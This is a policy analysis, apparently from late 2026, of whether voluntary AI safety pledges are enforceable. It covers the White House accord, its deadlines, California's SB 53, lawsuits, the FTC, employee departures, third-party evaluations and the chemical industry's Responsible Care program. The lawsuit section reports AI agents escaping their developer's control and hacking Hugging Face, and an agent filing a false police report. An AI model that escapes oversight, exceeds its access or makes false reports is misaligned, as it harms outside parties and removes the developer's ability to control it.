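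The accord set no deadlines when the companies signed it. A company that had done nothing by the following summer could say it was still preparing, without having missed a deadline.

### The companies that did not sign

More than 30 people sat at the table with Trump, and six companies signed. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Both had signed the White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, so they evidently do not object to voluntary safety promises in general. Microsoft had also taken part in the August meeting about government review.

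Microsoft's absence matters more. It holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which both accepted the four layers, but it is also developing its own models and is free to skip the layers for those. If Microsoft or Amazon gained ground by testing less, the six signatories could fairly say that their pledge had put them at a disadvantage.

### Deadlines for December and January

On the day of the accord, Trump said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". In October a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A 120-day period starting in mid-October would end in mid-February 2027.

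On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced five commitments with dates. xAI appears on the list as SpaceX, its parent company. Three of the commitments fall due on 31 December 2026 and two on 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The wording is loose enough that a company could meet each one in a thin way or a substantial one:

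| Due | Commitment | The least that would meet the words | What would satisfy an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Giving existing staff a new title | A team that can see all training and testing and reports to directors |
| 31 December | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | The auditor's name, scope of work and level of access |
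| 31 December | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public statement with some dates in it | A date for each control, covering internal tests as well as products |
| 31 January | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | A private document | Published rules specific enough for an auditor to find a breach |
| 31 January | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | An attempt to arrange the meeting | A meeting, and a public summary of what the directors found |

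The last commitment is the weakest, because the White House announced only that each company "will aim to" hold the review. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes that phrase. A company whose directors do not meet until March would have missed this aim but would not have violated the commitment.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The auditors must be in place a month before the standards they will presumably audit against are due. The directors are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so their first review might only confirm that the standards exist. The auditors' findings have no deadline.

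Still, the deadlines improve the accord. From 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would suggest that the company had missed the deadline. The Seoul deadline worked similarly, and most of the companies that ever published a framework did so around the date they had agreed to.

The government's own ability to check compliance is in some doubt. The federal center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, is the natural place for technical staff who could judge an audit. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that in November the center's officials faced a request to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The administration has also praised the accord as its own achievement, so it has little reason to publicize a signatory's failure to meet its commitments.

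### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, saying that "the biggest people in the world signed that" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). The comparison overstates the accord's force, since citizens can usually go to court to enforce a constitution. But a moral obligation to a president still matters to companies that depend on the government for contracts, permits and chip exports. Breaking a promise made in front of Trump could hurt them more than breaking one made to the public. This protection lasts only while he cares about the promise, and the companies' 2023 pledge lost its sponsor within 18 months.

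David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". He also called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference at which 44 countries planned the postwar financial system. That conference led to a treaty and to two institutions with their own staff and money, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, while the accord has a task force and a series of meetings.

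The signatories were less enthusiastic. Amodei called it "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That description is unfair to the third layer, which calls for an outsider. It fits the standards better, because the companies will write them together and the auditors will probably have little else to measure the companies by.

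Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, viewed the accord more favorably in the Associated Press report on the signing. He thought it balanced regulation with the freedom innovation needs, and he considered improvements in safety and security innovation too. A rule written in 2026 could well require a method that is obsolete two years later. His colleague Robin Jia was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected incidents like that summer's to have greater consequences as models improved.

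Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach altogether. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions could reduce the risks, because the companies make those decisions and the public bears the consequences. Askell and colleagues explained drug companies' caution in the same way. A company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, without having to trust them first. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had similarly called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not sign.

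Barbry had doubts about enforcement but thought that voluntary codes like this one "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation grow louder. The accord could also make a later law easier to write, because lawmakers who want to require audits will need auditors who know how to examine a frontier model, and six companies are now supposed to be hiring such auditors.

### Whether signing together changes the temptation

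A company that is alone in keeping a safety pledge pays for the safety work and loses customers to faster rivals. If its rivals keep the same pledge, it no longer loses those customers. This is the best argument for a joint accord, but a company can still gain by being the only one to break it.

Some invented figures show how much remains. Suppose the controls and audits cost each company $100 million a year. If the other five ignore the accord, a company that complies also loses $200 million in sales to them, so it would save $300 million by ignoring the accord too. If the other five comply, a company that secretly skips the work saves its $100 million and takes perhaps $150 million in sales from its slower rivals, a gain of $250 million. By the rough test for a self-interested company, with a loss of trust worth $500 million if someone discovers the breach and no legal penalty, a company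 keeps the pledge if the chance of discovery is at least

300 / 500 = 60 percent when the others cheat, and

250 / 500 = 50 percent when the others comply.

Signing together helps only a little in this example, and somebody still has to inspect. The size of the effect depends on the figures. If a cheat could gain no sales because the other signatories complied, for example, the chance of discovery would need to be only 20 percent.

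An outside auditor could make a breach much more likely to be discovered, provided that other people learn what the auditor finds. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors. The other five signatories may learn of a breach if the company admits it at one of their regular meetings, or from employees who change jobs. Publishing the audit results would do more than either to reveal breaches, and would also reassure an honest company that its rivals were complying.

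Another reason the companies probably have little temptation to break this accord is that it asks so little of them. The Associated Press reported that they were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to. An auditor's fee is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model. All six may well comply, but that would be little evidence of how they would behave under a pledge that required them to give up a product launch. Amodei, Altman and Musk had offered a more demanding commitment in September, on condition that others joined in. Meeting that condition was the hard part, and the accord did not attempt it, although it brought together three of the right companies.

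### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the accord, and Trump did not present it as something they might join. The same day, he described AI as a contest between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place". The two governments had discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, and during Xi's visit in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel could help if a model from one country attacked systems in the other, but it does not commit any developer in either country to testing or auditing its models.

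Trump said he had not wanted to go further, "because we're leading". Much of the evidence on pledges suggests that a lead is a reason to go further, since the leader loses the least by holding back. The leader also has the most to offer a rival in exchange for matching restraint. Once the rival has caught up, restraint requires each side to give up a chance of winning.

None of the three Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration of 21 September, so neither government has accepted mandatory testing that would apply to both countries' companies.

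The gap matters most for models that anyone can download. These include many of the best Chinese models, which American companies use. A user can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its maker cannot repair it afterwards. American signatories can therefore point to rivals outside the accord, whatever the other five do. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks already let them consider such models when deciding how much protection is enough, and the accord's signatories did not agree to give up those exceptions.

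## What has held companies to their pledges

When companies sign a pledge together, each loses less by keeping it, but a company can still gain by breaking it. Someone therefore has to penalize companies that do. Lawmakers, employees, outside evaluators, investors and customers could each do this, and all of them had a chance to in 2026.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California was the first state to pass a law aimed at frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large frontier developer must write, publish and implement a safety framework, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Since January 2026, it has been illegal for a company to break its own framework or mislead the public about whether it is following it. The maximum penalty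 is $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, and officials check that evidence. The researchers think California still needs stronger evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents.

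The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported in November that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

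In the European Union, the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice of July 2025. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign but still has to meet the act's requirements, so it must prove its compliance in some other way. From August 2026, the European Commission could fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

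### The first tests in California

About six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the model could not work alone for long, but the Midas Project doubted this because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

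Because California enforces what a company wrote, a company whose wording is ambiguous, as OpenAI said its own was, has a defense.

The law also did not cover the worst accident of its first year, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

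California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws. He opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

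Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says that weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of obstructing his inquiry. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

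No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta wins, any reassuring public statement about safety could expose a company to a lawsuit in California, whether or not it appears in a framework. His office is also expanding its expertise through a new AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

Private groups can use the same unfair competition law. In November, four of them, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, drew up a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks court orders, not damages. Its examples include an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

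### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the investigation had begun in the summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

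The FTC is using its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company falsely tells customers that it has a safeguard, the agency can treat the claim much like any other false claim about a product. In a first case it usually obtains an order, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks that order.

Anthropic said the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A company would take that risk more seriously than a $1 million fine. But the president appoints the FTC's commissioners, so the agency may lose interest when the administration does.

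### Promising less

A company can avoid breaking an enforceable promise by promising less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and describe it honestly, "changing it as needed".

With a rival ahead, the invented company from earlier would lose $600 million by keeping its pledge, an expected $250 million by breaching it secretly, and $100 million by rewriting it openly. A $1 million penalty, with a 50% chance of discovery, would raise the expected cost of a secret breach to only $250.5 million. If a court counted 100 separate violations and penalized each one, the expected cost would be $300 million. Rewriting the pledge would still cost $100 million, because SB 53 lets a company amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

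The law makes secret breaches less attractive but doesn't make it harder for a company to openly retreat from a pledge. That is still an improvement, since people can argue with a published reason. But a cautious lawyer would also advise the company to leave numbers and absolute promises out of the next version of its pledge.

Some companies have acted as if they had received that advice. By June 2026, xAI had dropped its limit on Grok's answers to restricted questions, and Anthropic replaced firm requirements with public goals less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in the same period, so the law has not led every company to promise less.

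### Employees

Employees are the people most likely to notice that a company has departed from a pledge. They can also hurt the company by quitting in response, because a frontier developer cannot easily replace its best researchers.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

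On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A researcher who leaves can speak more freely, and the company loses their skill and some of its reputation. It also loses someone who would have objected from inside, so leaving may do more harm than good if managers listen to such objections. OpenAI's managers have not always listened. The company tested GPT-4o in a week despite employees' complaints, and its executives reportedly dismissed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

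The day after Bengio's essay, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

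Both sides could be partly right. A company has to protect unreleased work, and an evaluator learns little from staff who are afraid to say too much. An outsider would need to read the messages to judge. But whichever side is right, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to speak openly, and the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

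SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that these employees can sue. METR is a private nonprofit, so the law may not protect employees who report dangers to it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law covers.

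Anthropic's delay of its next training run, about two months after Coxon resigned, is the best evidence that employees can influence a company. But Amodei may simply have believed the delay was necessary, and outsiders cannot tell how much the pressure influenced him. The employees' open letter in July had less visible effect, since the accord their employers signed two months later did not mention pace.

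### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator may find a danger that a company has missed or would rather not find, but companies still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68 percent of the 519 evaluations it traced from 75 system cards were internal. The same few outside organizations appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

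*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines what happens after an evaluator finds something. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a real hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

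For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific response that the company had publicly announced and linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. In 154 cases (86 percent), they found no response that was both specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action in only one case.

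The 86 percent counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the share of warnings that companies ignored may be lower. Companies have ordinary reasons to do either, since an announcement draws attention to a weakness. Casper and colleagues established that the public usually cannot tell whether a finding changed anything. That alone weakens evaluation as a check on pledges, because a company loses no trust for neglecting a warning if nobody can tell that it did.

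In September, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a joint body to test models, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wanted common standards of measurement, a way to tell people outside the company about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December will have no duty, and no clear right, to tell the public anything.

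### Grades

The Future of Life Institute's safety index gives the public something simpler than a technical report. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute also graded the nine companies in six areas:

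| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at preparing to control AI that could threaten humanity. Publishing a document is much easier than solving that problem, so one would expect this pattern if companies mostly did what was easiest.

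A ranking puts little pressure on the company at the top. Axios reported that reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, yet those four companies took the top four places. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise in February and still ranked first in July because the other companies had promised less. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a new framework in April. It may have wanted a better grade, but it also had to comply with a California law.

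### Investors and customers

In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Nine days later it raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, in the largest public offering on record. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in such a filing, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

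The disclosure did not drive investors away. They did not punish Anthropic for restraint either, since its shares rose when the market opened after it announced the training delay, but a six-week delay is a small test. When more was at stake, investors worked against pledges. Microsoft reportedly obtained a veto over the merger that OpenAI's Charter might have called for, and OpenAI's later investors made their funding conditional on changes to its structure.

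Klein and Leffler's theory requires customers to notice when a company breaks its promise, but AI customers often cannot. A bank that uses a chatbot would notice if the chatbot leaked its data, but it might never notice that the developer had skipped a test for biological weapons. Many of the people a broken safety pledge would harm are also not customers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and they could have done so whether or not it bought anything from OpenAI.

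Some customers want fewer limits. The Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers had identified the industry's shift to military use as an emerging risk, and it listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had once banned such uses.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Frontier AI pledges are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the 1980s the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, created Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where citizens and governments distrust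 an industry's self-control.

Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Like today's safety frameworks, the codes let each company set the important numbers. A member had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. It assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

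*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether joining the program led companies to pollute less, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the federal government. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

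They first weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, using the size of spill that requires emergency action. That size is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year, they then predicted every plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted scored poorly. A company counted as improving if its plants' average score got better from one year to the next.

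Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join the program. In the main models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter model that removed fixed differences between companies or plants, and there the gap was no longer statistically significant. That model's estimate came only from companies that joined or left during the period, because the others' membership never changed. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

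The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. Members did not speed up, so the acceleration came from companies outside the program. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have turned public attention towards those companies. They also considered explanations more favorable to members, who may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start, or may have had fewer easy reductions left.

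They attributed this to the lack of penalties, which let a company join, enjoy the program's good name and do little. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discussed three versions of this problem: the worst performers may join for cover, members may stop trying once they are in, and outsiders may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had identified similar weaknesses and argued that self-regulation should not be left to the industry alone.

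Yosie, an industry representative, objected in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes, and that the industry had added a mandatory security program with outside verification. Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production for most of the industry's improvement. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs have impartial checks, often by third parties, and are backed by the threat of regulation or of pressure from campaigners. He cited a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

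Some later research has been more favorable to the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by about two thirds. Estimates for toxic pollution in the same period were as unfavorable as King and Lenox's. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Even if a program cannot make companies do things they don't want to do, it can help them do what they already want to do by spreading good methods.

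### How far the parallel holds

On that reading, joint pledges should work best for measures like protecting model weights, since a developer loses a valuable asset if a thief copies them, and worst for delaying a release, where the developer bears the cost and the public gets most of the benefit.

The White House accord resembles early Responsible Care in several ways. In both cases, an accident damaged a whole industry's reputation, and the companies agreed on procedures rather than results and set no penalty for members who did nothing. But the accord requires an outside auditor from the beginning.

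Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies, whereas the first companies to sign the 2023 White House pledge later disclosed the most about their safety work. Disclosure is only indirect evidence of safety, but it doesn't suggest that frontier AI pledges have mainly attracted the worst performers.

Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They had ten years of compulsory reports on actual emissions and hundreds of non-members for comparison, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. The nearest equivalent for AI, Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House pledge, measured what companies had published.

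Nuclear power is a closer comparison because, like frontier AI, it involved few companies. American nuclear operators set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful, according to King and Lenox. But regulation also limited economic competition between the operators, and the institute was backed by the threat of action from the federal regulator. The institute twice passed its own assessment of an operator to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier developers compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and no American regulator yet has a settled power to shut down a model based on an auditor's findings.
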